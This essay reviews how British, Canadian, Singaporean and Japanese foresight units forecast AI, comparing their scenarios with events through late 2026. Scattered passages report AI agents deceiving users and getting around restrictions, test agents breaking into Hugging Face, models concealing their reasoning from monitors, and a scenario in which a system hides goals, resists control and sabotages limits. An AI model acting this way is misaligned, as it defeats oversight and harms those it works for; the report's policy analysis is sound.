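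Long forecasts need institutions that last as long as the forecasts do. A unit with a 5% chance of closing each year has a 36% chance of surviving for 20 years, and a unit with a 10% chance of closing each year has a 12% chance. The British team that began checking old technology lists in 2015 belonged to the Cabinet Office programme, which ended long before the lists reached their 20-year horizon. Japan can report on forecasts from the 1970s because it has kept its surveys going and hired people to review past ones. The surveys have had only modest influence on policy, which may be one reason no government has stopped them.

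Closures can therefore bias the evidence as well as reduce it. If governments tend to close the units that contradict them, most of the surviving long records will come from units that caused little trouble, and evaluators will learn less about the warnings leaders most wanted to avoid. The Strategic Futures Group had already drafted its 2025 edition, but unless ODNI releases the text, nobody will be able to check in 2045 whether it was right.

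## What foresight units said about AI before ChatGPT

Foresight units wrote about AI for about twenty years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Nearly all said AI would matter, which was not hard to foresee because computer scientists had said so since the 1950s. Governments also needed to know which tasks machines would do first, when, and who would build the machines.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. As of late 2026, these models can hold conversations, write software, do research-level mathematics and work for hours with little supervision. A few private companies, mostly American and Chinese, build them. Robots that handle ordinary objects are much less advanced.

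### Britain's Cognitive Systems project

The Cognitive Systems project of 2002–03 asked brain scientists and computer scientists what they could learn from each other. It looked 10 to 20 years ahead, to 2013–2023. Sharpe (2003) wrote the paper on practical uses, *Foresight Cognitive Systems Project Applications and Impact*, and described it as one person's view, written quickly and with little input from specialists.

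Sharpe observed that computers could already do some things people find hard, such as playing chess and planning deliveries. He listed understanding language, speech, making sense of a scene, picking things up and planning a path across a room as tasks that are easy for people but were hard for computers. The list was accurate in 2003, and Sharpe warned that nobody knew which problems would prove deceptively difficult. But the list gave ministers no reason to expect that machines would master language long before housework.

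*Where brains meet technology*, the Office of Science and Technology's summary of the project, said that more computing power alone would not take machines from recognising speech to natural dialogue. This was partly right, because researchers also needed a new design for neural networks, the transformer, which a team at Google published in 2017. But the transformer did not come from studying the brain, where the project's organisers hoped to find new ideas. Much of the progress since then has come from training larger models on more data with more computing power, and an official who relied on the summary would have underestimated how much this could achieve.

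Sharpe also repeated an estimate that the brain performs 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second, based on 10<sup>15</sup> connections between brain cells, each performing ten operations a second. He calculated that a £1,000 computer would reach this speed in 2030 if chips kept improving at the usual rate. A graphics card that Nvidia launched in 2025 for about £1,000 can perform nearly 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> of the simple, low-precision operations that AI models use each second, or about a fifth of the brain estimate. At ordinary precision, it reaches less than 1% of the estimate.

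Sharpe reported that most researchers thought it too simplistic to predict human-level AI from such comparisons. He still expected that cheap computing power might bring a "Cambrian explosion" of new systems, and the timing was good, since neural networks began to improve rapidly around 2012, when researchers trained them on graphics chips.

Some of his other predictions also look good. He expected software tutors that could work out what a student had misunderstood. He thought that people would become attached to artificial companions, that companies might exploit those feelings, and that there would be virtual agents "you might not want your children playing with". By 2025 American families were suing chatbot companies over harm to their children. He pointed out that machines can copy what they have learned to one another, which lets them gain experience much faster than people can.

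He was too optimistic about cars. He imagined cars on a motorway in about 2023 coordinating with one another to avoid a crash. Driverless taxis now work in only some cities, but people still drive most cars.

The project also anticipated a combination of neuroscience and AI skills that later succeeded in Britain. Demis Hassabis, who had a doctorate in neuroscience, co-founded the AI company DeepMind in London in 2010. Nothing suggests that the project led to DeepMind, but the organisers were right that each field could contribute to the other.

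### The paper on robot rights

In December 2006 the government published the Sigma and Delta scans, two large scanning exercises with 246 short papers on the next 50 years. "Robo-rights: Utopian dream or rise of the machines?", a paper by the consultancy Outsights and the pollster Ipsos MORI, attracted the most attention.

In a blog post titled *The Rights of Robot*, the British roboticist Alan Winfield (2007) summarised and criticised a horizon-scanning paper on robot rights. By his account, the paper was just over 700 words long and claimed that if robots gained artificial intelligence, there might be calls to give them human rights. The scanners rated this one star out of three for likelihood and expected it in 21 to 50 years or more. They also discussed robots that would vote, pay taxes and receive housing and health care.

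Two news sites mentioned the condition in their articles but left it out of their headlines. InformationWeek's *Robots Will Get Same Rights As Humans* presented a possibility as a forecast, and techpartner.news' *UK research calls for robot rights* presented it as a recommendation. The Register's *Thinktank kicks off robotic civil rights debate* added "Must be Christmas" and called future robot citizens "roboplebs". Winfield asked whether he was reading a government report or a script from the cartoon *Futurama*.

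The rating system made the paper easier to misreport. Winfield wondered whether one star meant a 33% chance. If the scanners had written "about 5%", careful journalists would have known what the scanners believed, though others could still have left the figure out.

Winfield thought the chance of robots having rights within 20 to 50 years was negligible, because robots were then about as intelligent as insects. He could imagine eventually giving rights to robots that could, for example, discuss art, philosophy and mathematics with people. Less than 20 years later, AI models can discuss all three, though they are mostly software rather than robots. Sentience was another of his conditions, and nobody knows whether these models meet it.

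The scanners' main claim came true before their forecast period, which begins in 2027. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a legal status of "electronic persons" for the most advanced robots. Idaho and Utah have since passed laws to prevent AI from becoming a legal person. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic started a research programme on whether its models' welfare might matter, and let some of them end abusive conversations. Legislators and companies now take the paper's question seriously, though no country gives machines the vote or housing, and none may ever do so.

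The reaction shows why a unit might avoid publishing unlikely ideas. Journalists mocked the paper within days, but events took years to make its question look sensible. By then the officials responsible had probably moved to other jobs. Peter Ho warned in 2010 that Singapore's planners faced a similar pressure.

There is no direct evidence that the mockery made British scanners more cautious. The technology reviews of 2010 and 2012 were tamer, but the government had commissioned them to find sources of economic growth, which is enough to explain the difference. A unit could reduce the risk by publishing unlikely ideas as a group, each with a probability and a sentence on what would have to happen first.

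### Canada, Singapore and Britain on robots and jobs

By the 2010s foresight units wrote about AI mainly as a threat to jobs. Policy Horizons Canada's *MetaScan* (2012) listed AI, robots, sensors, data analytics, 3D printing and virtual telepresence among the digital technologies that would shape the world. The unit's *Scan of emerging issues* (2016) opened with the same list. In the foreword to *The Future of Work* (2019), the unit wrote that AI, automation and telepresence could "disrupt work as we know it". This warning was hardly more specific than the one in 2012, although AI had changed enormously since then.

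MetaScan 3, based on a 2013 study, says the most about AI. Policy Horizons Canada wrote in it that AI was still "task-specific" but that the next step was for computers to learn general knowledge they could use in new situations, which describes well what happened. The unit also expected AI to take over routine mental work and imagined a service company in which AI provided all the services. It thought each pupil might have an AI teacher, with human teachers overseeing. Students around the world now use chatbots to study, but few schools have reorganised teaching this way.

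The study's warning that the next decade "could be a period of jobless growth" proved wrong. Canada added well over two million jobs between 2013 and 2023, and unemployment fell to a record low of about 5% in 2022. AI may still reduce employment, but a government that had prepared for mass unemployment by 2023 would have prepared too early.

Policy Horizons also misjudged where the surprises would come from. It called digital technology, including AI, the most mature of its four groups, and expected the greatest surprise from synthetic biology. Its choice of experts may help explain this. It listed 33 people it had consulted on neuroscience, AI and robotics, including respected AI researchers such as Alan Mackworth, but not Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio or Richard Sutton, three pioneers of modern machine learning who worked at Canadian universities. In 2012 Hinton and two students won a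 leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin with a neural network, and Google bought their company in March 2013.

British horizon scanners missed a similar opportunity. The Government Office for Science commissioned Penders (2014) to write about robotics in *Robotics Horizon*, whose contributors were mostly university roboticists. Penders quoted the science minister's prediction that robots would "revolutionise our economy and society over the next 20 years". He also noted that no robot could do everything a human can and that walking around an ordinary home had proved very hard for machines.

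But the paper did not discuss machine learning and AI separately, and left a fuller treatment of such technologies to an industry roadmap then in preparation. This was reasonable for a paper about robots, but it meant that the scan concentrated on robotics, which would advance more slowly than AI. Penders dated the paper February 2014, a month after Google agreed to buy DeepMind.

GO-Science published a report on AI in November 2016. It explained machine learning and discussed its use in public services, its effects on work, and the danger that a system trained on past data would treat people unfairly. It was right to emphasise fairness and accountability. In 2020 England's exam regulator used a statistical model to set grades for pupils whose exams the government had cancelled, and the government abandoned the results within days because so many pupils thought them unjust. The model was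 much simpler than modern AI but raised the same problems.

Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures listed "human substitution" as one of its driving forces for 2035, but the category was too broad to show which jobs would go first. The centre's leaders did not claim they could do better. In the foreword to its *SIGHT* (2014), Peter Ong, then head of the civil service, recalled that officials had worried around 2005 about oil running short, before shale gas made energy cheap. He concluded that disruptions, including new combinations of technologies, were "almost impossible to predict".

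### How Japan's surveys divided up AI

After ChatGPT became popular, Kishimoto and Tomizawa of NISTEP searched the institute's surveys since 1971 for AI-related topics. The surveys had covered AI for decades, but their format made it hard to foresee a general-purpose system.

The tenth survey, in 2014, had 114 information technology topics in 12 groups. AI was one group, vision and language processing were another, and software was a third, according to Yokoo and Koshiba. About half of all survey respondents answered questions in only one group. A modern AI model translates, describes pictures and writes programs, so it belongs in all three groups. Experts could have predicted the right year for each of these tasks without realizing that one system would perform them all.

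Many of that survey's forecasts fell on exactly 2020 or 2025. Experts gave 2025 for many technologies that have not arrived, so a 2025 forecast for a language task may be less impressive than it looks now.

Respondents did recognise that AI was unusual. In its summary of the results, NISTEP reported that information technology topics were rated important overall, and that many were highly uncertain and raised ethical questions. It also reported that experts rated data science topics as less important than others in the same fields. That lower rating now looks like a mistake, because modern AI depends on very large datasets.

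For the next survey, NISTEP combined information technology with services, previously a separate field, according to its *第11回科学技術予測調査 デルファイ調査結果速報* (2019). By then it was using natural language processing, the branch of AI that produced ChatGPT, to help gather and analyse information for the survey, according to its *第11回科学技術予測調査 ST Foresight 2019 の概要* (2019).

### General-purpose models, private companies and loss of control

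The table compares the three British and Canadian documents with the most detailed claims.

| Question | Sharpe (2003) | Policy Horizons Canada, MetaScan 3 (2014) | Penders (2014) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would AI matter? | Yes, profoundly | Yes, but synthetic biology was more likely to surprise | Yes, through robots |
| Which tasks first? | Driving, tutoring, companionship, care | Services, routine office work, driving, tutoring | Factory work, farming, care |
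| When? | By 2023: about right for tutors and companions, too early for cars | By 2023–2028: about right for services, too early for job losses | Within 20 years: too soon to judge |
| Who would build it? | Perhaps a few dominant companies | Perhaps large companies that automate services worldwide | Compared countries rather than companies |

None of these documents predicted that researchers would train one system on an enormous amount of text and find that it could do a wide range of mental work. Policy Horizons came closest with its remark about general knowledge, but it described the results as separate products for homes, cars, farms and schools. A reader would therefore have prepared for many small changes instead of one large one.

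Sharpe and Policy Horizons both saw that a few companies might become very powerful. Sharpe recalled how Microsoft and Intel had dominated personal computing, and wrote that a company that controlled one layer of a new technology would win a "huge" prize. That fits Nvidia, whose chips most AI companies use. But Sharpe saw no particular reason either to expect such dominance in AI or to rule it out. Policy Horizons asked whether "large, well-funded companies" would automate local services around the world, but didn't answer.

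Policy Horizons and Sharpe both overlooked the cost of training, the main cause of the concentration. Policy Horizons expected companies to add AI to their products "often at near-zero incremental cost", and Sharpe's calculation concerned a £1,000 computer. Developers now spend hundreds of millions of dollars or more on a leading model, a sum few universities or governments can afford. A finance ministry that had expected such costs in 2014 might have thought differently about public computing facilities.

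The units did worst at anticipating the risk that a capable system would act against its instructions. Developers have now documented many cases of this, including AI agents that deceived their users or got around restrictions. Sharpe warned of "unwelcome surprises" when many automated systems interact, as they had in stock markets, and said that it would be hard to establish who was responsible. Penders listed as an open problem whether a robot would do what it was supposed to in an unpredictable environment. These were useful warnings about unreliable machines, but neither writer described a machine that understands what people want and does something else.

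The references in MetaScan 3 include an essay on the ethics of AI by Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, which discusses how to keep a machine safe if it is more intelligent than people. Policy Horizons did not mention that problem, although it discussed who would be to blame if a self-driving car crashed. In 2013 many AI researchers would have considered the safety of such machines too speculative a subject for a government report.

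### What AI researchers expected at the time

Foresight units consult experts, so it would be unfair to expect the units to predict much more than the AI field itself did. At a 2006 conference marking fifty years of AI research, the organisers asked participants when computers would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. About 41% said in more than 50 years, and another 41% said never. Most of them would probably have considered the one-star rating for robot rights too high.

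Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed several groups of AI experts in 2012 and 2013. The typical respondent thought there was an even chance that by about 2040 machines could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. That date was after the period MetaScan 3 covered, so Policy Horizons had reason to concentrate on narrower uses.

In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 352 machine learning researchers when AI would be able to do particular tasks. The median forecasts gave an even chance that AI would translate as well as an amateur by about 2024, which was close, and write a good high-school essay by about 2026, which was about three years late. The researchers didn't expect AI to prove theorems worthy of the best mathematics journals until around 2060, which was more than 30 years too late.

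In an earlier survey, AI researchers forecast that AI would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by around 2060. A similar survey in the summer of 2022, months before ChatGPT, put the date at 2059. A year later, the forecast had moved to 2047. Most of the field was therefore surprised too.

A few researchers were more optimistic. In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, put the chance of human-level AI by 2028 at 50%. In 2003 Sharpe had told his readers about the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected machines to match people by about 2029. Sharpe chose to stay on "the conservative side of prediction", which was defensible because Kurzweil had also made some wild forecasts. But foresight units could still have included a scenario in which these optimists were right, since a scenario only has to be plausible. Leaving it out was where they most clearly fell short of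 what they could have known.

### What governments did before 2022

The clearest response to any of these documents was a modest call for research proposals that combined brain science and computing. Foresight (2004), a review of the Cognitive Systems project a year after it ended, reports that four research councils and the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, issued the call and had received 15 proposals by December 2004. The project had cost £355,000. According to The Register, the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, used the 2006 scans to support a request for money, but this does not show whether anyone used the papers on AI.

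Governments then made much larger decisions that are hard to trace to foresight. In March 2017 Canada announced the first national AI strategy, with C$125 million in funding, and built it around institutes in Edmonton, Montreal and Toronto, where Sutton, Bengio and Hinton worked. Policy Horizons had not listed any of the three among its experts. Singapore set up a national AI programme the same year. Britain followed in 2018 with nearly £1 billion of public and private investment and a new advisory body on data ethics.

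GO-Science's 2016 report may have helped prepare officials for the British decisions. But the government had also commissioned an independent review of the AI industry, and the Royal Society and the British Academy had called for a body to oversee the use of data. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo had beaten one of the world's best Go players, which gave every government an obvious reason to take an interest in AI. The British decisions would probably have come at about the same time without any foresight reports.

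In September 2021, 14 months before ChatGPT, the British government's National AI Strategy acknowledged the danger that the earlier foresight documents had left out. It said the government took seriously the long-term risk from "non-aligned" artificial general intelligence, meaning a highly capable system whose goals differ from those of its makers. The Office for AI, a policy unit set up to support the industry, led work on the strategy.

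## Government scenarios for advanced AI since 2023

The UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science) wrote five scenarios for AI in 2030 to prepare for the first international summit on AI safety, which Britain hosted in November 2023. It replaced them with a new set in June 2026. These scenarios are easier for outsiders to check than most, because GO-Science scored each one and listed events that might lead to it.

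### From 32 combinations to five scenarios

GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) uses five critical uncertainties instead of the usual two axes: how capable AI becomes, who controls it and can access it, how safe it is, how much people use it, and how well countries cooperate. Officials collected 27 uncertain factors from research and workshops and grouped them into these five. They described two extreme outcomes for each uncertainty, which gives 32 combinations.

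The team then used a technique called morphological analysis to look for outcomes that were very unlikely to occur together. Five axes form ten pairs, and each pair has four possible pairings of outcomes, so the check takes 40 judgements. Each pairing appears in eight of the 32 combinations, so if experts decide, for example, that very capable AI and strong global cooperation do not go together, they remove a quarter of the possible futures.

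These checks left 13 combinations. Experts voted on them, and GO-Science chose the five it considered most diverse and interesting, not necessarily the most likely. It then replaced the extremes with scores from 1 to 5 and wrote a narrative for each scenario. More than 70 experts contributed, but GO-Science warned that it had worked quickly and might have missed some evidence.

In the table, a high access score means that AI is open to many developers, and a high safety score means that it is safe.

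| Scenario | The world in 2030 | Capability | Access | Safety | Use | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Open source developers release autonomous agents, which cause accidents, attacks and scientific discoveries | 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Large companies' specialised systems automate many jobs, and the public protests | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
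| AI "Wild West" | Many moderately capable systems, some from authoritarian states, feed a wave of fraud | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife Edge | A big company sells a system that can do almost anything, and nobody can fully test it | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| AI Disappoints | AI remains unreliable, and investors turn to fusion and quantum computing | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

### The 2023 scenarios compared with events

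GO-Science gave each scenario two to four turning points set in 2025. These are the easiest parts to check, although some of the verdicts below depend on judgement.

| Scenario | Turning points expected in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Conflict disrupts chip supplies; open source researchers find ways to use less computing power; hostile groups follow their work | No such disruption, though Chinese developers facing export controls did release efficient open models |
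| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Data centre shortages and better returns push companies towards specialised systems; inflation keeps labour expensive | Companies wanted more data centres than they could get, but kept building general models |
| AI "Wild West" | Criminals get AI tools made for fraud; new online platforms moderate badly; authoritarian states sell cheap, capable AI abroad | Mostly happened; the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model in January |
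| Advanced AI on a Knife Edge | A new design restores faith in scaling; firms that keep their workers do better; rivalry speeds up progress; AI produces a major medical breakthrough | Models that reason step by step renewed progress and rivalry was fierce, but there was no comparable medical breakthrough |
| AI Disappoints | Investors abandon AI, causing a brief financial crisis; the media mock AI companies | Outside funding for AI companies more than tripled |

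The AI Disappoints scenario, in which AI systems still struggle with complex reasoning and high-quality video in 2030, is already ruled out. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) puts the time horizons of the best public models at up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, mostly in software. The "moderately capable" systems of the Wild West scenario are out of date for the same reason. The AI Disrupts the Workforce scenario looks wrong about the kind of AI involved, since general models have advanced faster than specialised ones or robots.

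GO-Science's scenario "Advanced AI on a Knife Edge" comes closest to how AI capabilities have developed. It describes a system that can work on one task for days or weeks, and evaluators who cannot tell whether it behaves well only because it recognises a test. Researchers now face that problem with real models. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows.

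The most prescient passage is in Unpredictable Advanced AI, where agents hijack data and computing resources to reach their goals. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. These agents came from a large company, whereas GO-Science had expected such agents to come from open source developers and concluded that regulation might have to reach beyond the large companies.

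None of the five scenarios describes the present market. American companies keep the strongest models closed, while Chinese companies release open models that are some months behind. The open extreme of GO-Science's access axis combined small developers, modest computing needs and plentiful chips, so a large company that gives away a powerful model despite a chip shortage fits neither extreme.

The five scenarios also left out AI that is unsafe but very widely used. The only scenario that scores above 3 for use scores 4 for safety, and the two with poor safety score 2 and 3 for use. Experts had told GO-Science that the public and businesses were unlikely to trust systems with safety problems. The 32 members of the public who discussed the scenarios in workshops also put safety ahead of capability and use. But by late 2026 more than a billion people were using AI despite the documented misbehaviour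 of AI agents, contrary to the assumption behind the consistency check.

None of the 2023 scenarios included a developer that held back its best model because it was too risky. In Advanced AI on a Knife Edge, the new system passes the agreed checks and goes on sale. In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved a planned model after it fell short in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. To prepare for this situation, a government needs to know which models companies are running internally, but the 2023 scenarios gave officials little reason to ask.

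All five scenarios correctly include limited global cooperation. Six countries signed the declaration on AI safety that France organised in November 2026, but the United States and China did not. Because all five scenarios share this feature, it does not help anyone tell which one is coming.

The scores do not establish which scenario is closest, because a one-point change can produce a tie. If a judge gives December 2026 a 4 for capability, 3 for access, 2 for safety, 4 for use and 2 for cooperation, the differences add up to four points for the Wild West, the nearest scenario, and six for Knife Edge. If the judge raises capability to 5, both are five points away. The set still did fairly well on coverage, since the most serious developments of 2026 resemble something in at least one scenario, and three years remain before 2030.

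### Fifteen months before publication

GO-Science dated the full report January 2024, but it went online about 15 months later, on 28 April 2025, according to the update log on a discussion paper by the UK government (2023).

METR reported in November 2026 that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, models would handle tasks about 18 times as long after 15 months. This is only an illustration, because a scenario would not become 18 times less useful over that period. The rate is also uncertain. In January, METR (2026) had estimated the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days on a revised set of tasks and 109 days on the older set, which imply 35-fold and 18-fold increases over 15 months, respectively. The seven-month doubling time in METR's earlier research implies only about a fourfold increase.

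Revising the tasks also lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when it is scored automatically. A model with a 27-hour time horizon therefore cannot necessarily take over a job made up of 27-hour tasks.

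The delay probably did little harm inside government, where officials could use the scenarios before publication. GO-Science had also published a paper in October 2023 that covered possible scenarios for 2030. The delay did more harm to the businesses, local authorities and independent researchers who might have used or criticised the full narratives. By the time they could read about the turning points expected in 2025, nearly a third of that year was over. They also read that AI agents could do only "relatively basic tasks" on their own, which had been a fair description in 2023, but by March 2025 the time horizon was about an hour.

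### The revision of June 2026

GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) came out in the month it was dated. The office wrote it with the AI Security Institute and the science department, using nearly the same method as before. It separated job losses from how widely people use AI, because the old axis had wrongly combined the two. This made six critical uncertainties.

The new scenarios follow three trajectories. On the first, progress slows, and AI outperforms people at a minority of mental tasks by 2030. On the second, progress continues, and AI matches most people at most mental tasks. On the third, AI outperforms experts at almost all of them.

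| Scenario | Trajectory | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Slower progress | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | Slower progress | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | Continued progress | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | Continued progress | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | Rapid acceleration | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

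In Take-Off, companies automate AI research, and from 2029 each generation of AI rapidly improves the next. A partnership between the American government and the leading companies controls the best systems. Allies get limited access several months later, and the public later still. The leading system acquires hidden goals during training, including resisting human control. It sabotages work that might limit it and makes its failures look like isolated faults. Officials dismiss warnings because they fear falling behind China. The economy grows as fast as it did after the Second World War, but unemployment rises above recession levels.

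In 2023, GO-Science treated a self-improving superintelligence as a "wildcard", meaning something possible but unlikely by 2030. Less than three years later, it made a slightly weaker version, Take-Off, one of its five main scenarios, which shows how far official opinion had moved. Take-Off also pairs low security with high adoption, a combination missing from GO-Science's first set of scenarios.

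The revised set leaves out a world of very capable but little-used AI, which the first set had included. Every new scenario with a capability score of 3 or more has an adoption score of at least 4. GO-Science generally assumed that more capable AI would be used more widely, but acknowledged that this might be wrong. In 2026, only about one in four British firms used AI, and in those firms fewer than a third of employees did. A finance ministry might well want to plan for AI that can do most office work but that firms are slow to adopt.

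Augmented Growth, the most favourable scenario, corrects a bias in the first set. In 2023 GO-Science excluded largely benign futures on the grounds that they would probably require government action. Officials could use the 2023 scenarios to look for dangers, but the scenarios were less useful for working out how Britain could benefit if things went well.

### Is the slowest trajectory still plausible?

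Even on its slowest trajectory, GO-Science expected AI to be much better in 2030 than in 2026. AI would write nearly all code and complete tasks that take an experienced person days, but still struggle to produce new insights.

AI passed that limit in mathematics within four months. *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, describes how an OpenAI system proved the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about the limits of computation. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the problem for years, said the proof introduced a completely new construction. Because computers can check proofs, AI may be advancing faster in mathematics than in fields where answers are harder to check, such as strategy or medicine. The trajectory is therefore already wrong for mathematics but could still be right for other fields.

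The timing in Slow Burn is also hard to reconcile with the trend. In GO-Science's scenario, progress slows only after 2028. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months from 27 hours in November 2026, they will reach about 400 hours, or ten weeks of full-time work, by the start of 2028. For AI still to be limited to tasks shorter than a month at the start of 2030, the doubling time would have to lengthen now to more than 14 months.

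AI could stop improving, because the next models may need more chips and electricity than companies can obtain, and investors may stop paying for them. GO-Science placed a market crash in 2028. Shares in chip companies lost a quarter of their value in October and November 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St. But AI would keep the abilities it already has. The economic side of Slow Burn, with cautious firms, limited robots and little extra growth, remains plausible, but its account of what AI will be able to do looks too low.

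The middle trajectory may be too cautious as well. GO-Science called it a continuation of current progress and expected tasks of "a month or longer". The same report cites METR task lengths of about four minutes in March 2024 and 12 hours in February 2026, which imply a doubling about every three months. Elsewhere it uses an older doubling time of seven months. Even at that slower rate, 12 hours would grow to more than seven months of work by January 2030. GO-Science rightly warns against extrapolating from a single benchmark, but a reader could easily mistake its middle trajectory for the METR trend, which is well above it.

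### Who used the scenarios?

GO-Science says the first scenarios were "used widely across government" and remained in regular demand. Its evidence is one example from the Department of Health and Social Care.

Officials there adapted three of the scenarios, Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, to health and social care and extended each further into the future. They treated advanced AI as a certainty and asked how well the health service could deploy and govern it, and whether the service would come to depend on foreign suppliers. They then interviewed clinicians, regulators, AI specialists and others, and used their answers to refine the scenarios.

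Officials in a named department put serious work into this exercise, but GO-Science does not name a health policy or budget that changed as a result. The example also concerns the new scenarios, so it is weak evidence of how departments used the old ones. Thirteen government bodies, including the Treasury and the defence ministry, took part in workshops for the revision. Their participation shows interest across government, but they were there to help write the scenarios rather than to test policies with them. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) lists the intended uses but names no policy that the earlier set affected.

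GO-Science wrote the first set of scenarios for the 2023 summit, and they may have influenced it. Twenty-eight countries signed a declaration there on managing the risks of AI. But the government had already decided to hold the summit and had created a team to study frontier AI, so the scenarios did not prompt those plans, though they could have informed them. Departments may also have used the scenarios in confidential work, but the public evidence of their influence is much weaker than it is for the Future Flooding project.

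### Five futures without likelihoods

GO-Science does not estimate how likely its scenarios are. It argues that calculating probabilities cannot resolve the uncertainty when even the range of possible outcomes is unknown. Precise figures could give officials false confidence, and they might prepare only for the scenario rated most likely.

But officials need a rough probability to decide how much to spend, as in the example of the driverless buses. Suppose a retraining programme costs £1 billion and would save £5 billion if AI displaced workers on the scale of Transformation Economy or Take-Off, and nothing otherwise. The programme's expected savings exceed its cost if those two scenarios together have more than a 20% chance.

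Without official estimates, each department has to make its own, often without saying so. When the health department set aside both scenarios with slower progress, it in effect judged them unlikely or unimportant. GO-Science also makes such judgements in its key findings. It expects a few companies to keep dominating frontier AI, which suggests it thinks Open Frontier is less likely than the other scenarios, but a minister cannot tell whether that means a 40% or a 5% chance.

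Other parts of government have made more definite forecasts. In October 2023, alongside its papers for the summit, the UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* judged that generative AI was more likely to amplify existing risks by 2025 than to create wholly new ones. This judgement is vague, but it gives a date and a direction. Ministers have used single figures for AI's economic effect. According to Stan (2026), *UK AI growth figure of £400bn came from a Google report*, the government now expects AI to boost the economy by £120 billion by 2030. The minister for AI acknowledged that an earlier figure of £400 billion came from research that Google had commissioned. In GO-Science's scenarios, the effect ranges from minimal growth in Slow Burn to a boom in Take-Off, and in Transformation Economy job losses cancel out most of the gain.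 The £120 billion may be a sensible central estimate, but ministers cannot tell from the scenarios whether it is.

### Futures without British policy

GO-Science also left British government action out of both sets, which lets a team add its own policy to a scenario and ask what would change without first removing someone else's.

Leaving out government action makes every scenario unrealistic in a way that matters to its readers. In the first report, GO-Science called it "implausible to imagine the UK government does nothing" before 2030. The problem gets worse as Britain adopts more policies. The AI Security Institute, which helped to write the revision, is itself a government intervention, and it tests the models that the scenarios describe. A team using the scenarios to judge whether the institute deserves more money must first decide what the institute is already doing in each one.

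GO-Science did not apply the rule consistently. In Augmented Growth, the European Union and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which includes Britain, have agreed on safety standards for the most capable AI. Patients also benefit from transformed public services, which the government would have had to reform. Officials who use this scenario to test a proposal for international standards would be assuming that part of the proposal has already succeeded.

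Because the scenarios leave out policy, they also omit how companies and other governments might react to it. If Britain restricted a type of model, its developer might comply, withdraw from the country or ask Washington to object. Officials can use the scenarios to judge whether the restriction would be useful in each one, but they need a different exercise, such as a war game, to explore these reactions.

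### Canada's ranking and Singapore's silence

For *Disruptions on the Horizon* (2024), Policy Horizons Canada listed 35 possible disruptions and surveyed more than 500 people inside and outside government about each one's likelihood, impact and timing. "People cannot tell what is true and what is not" ranked first on likelihood and impact combined, and respondents expected it around 2027. Cyberattacks that disable critical infrastructure ranked fourth. "Artificial intelligence runs wild" ranked sixth, and respondents expected it somewhat later than the top-ranked disruption but within a decade.

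A ranking with dates is more useful to a deputy minister than five unweighted scenarios. It also showed that many respondents took AI seriously as a danger, which Policy Horizons had not done in its 2013 study. But the events are too vague to score. AI can now produce convincing fake voices and videos, yet most people can still find out who won an election, so fair judges might disagree about whether the top-ranked disruption has happened.

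The AI item has the same problem. Its description combined weak regulation, copyright infringement, bias, manipulation, attacks on infrastructure and heavy energy use. Some of these were already happening when the report came out, so respondents were partly predicting things that had already begun. Despite the item's title, Policy Horizons wrote more about rapid development and misuse than about systems that act against their instructions. There is little sign that the ranking changed policy. In April 2024, the Canadian government announced C$2.4 billion for AI, including money for a safety institute, but this was too close to the report's release for the ranking to be a likely cause.

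In *Foresight on AI* (2025), Policy Horizons went back to listing possibilities. It suggested, for example, that AI agents could act as personal assistants with little guidance, and that AI could help small groups overwhelm security organisations. Both warnings were reasonable, and the first soon came true. But most of the statements use the word "could", so readers cannot tell which possibilities the unit thought likely.

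Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures seems to have published no AI scenarios with scores or dates. It may have written some for ministers, since only part of its work is public. The government's main public plan, the National AI Strategy of December 2023, came from the officials responsible for digital policy and set practical targets, such as raising the number of AI specialists to 15,000. Nothing in the public record shows whether the centre influenced that plan or warned ministers about the AI agents that followed.

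## Probability forecasts and warning indicators as alternatives

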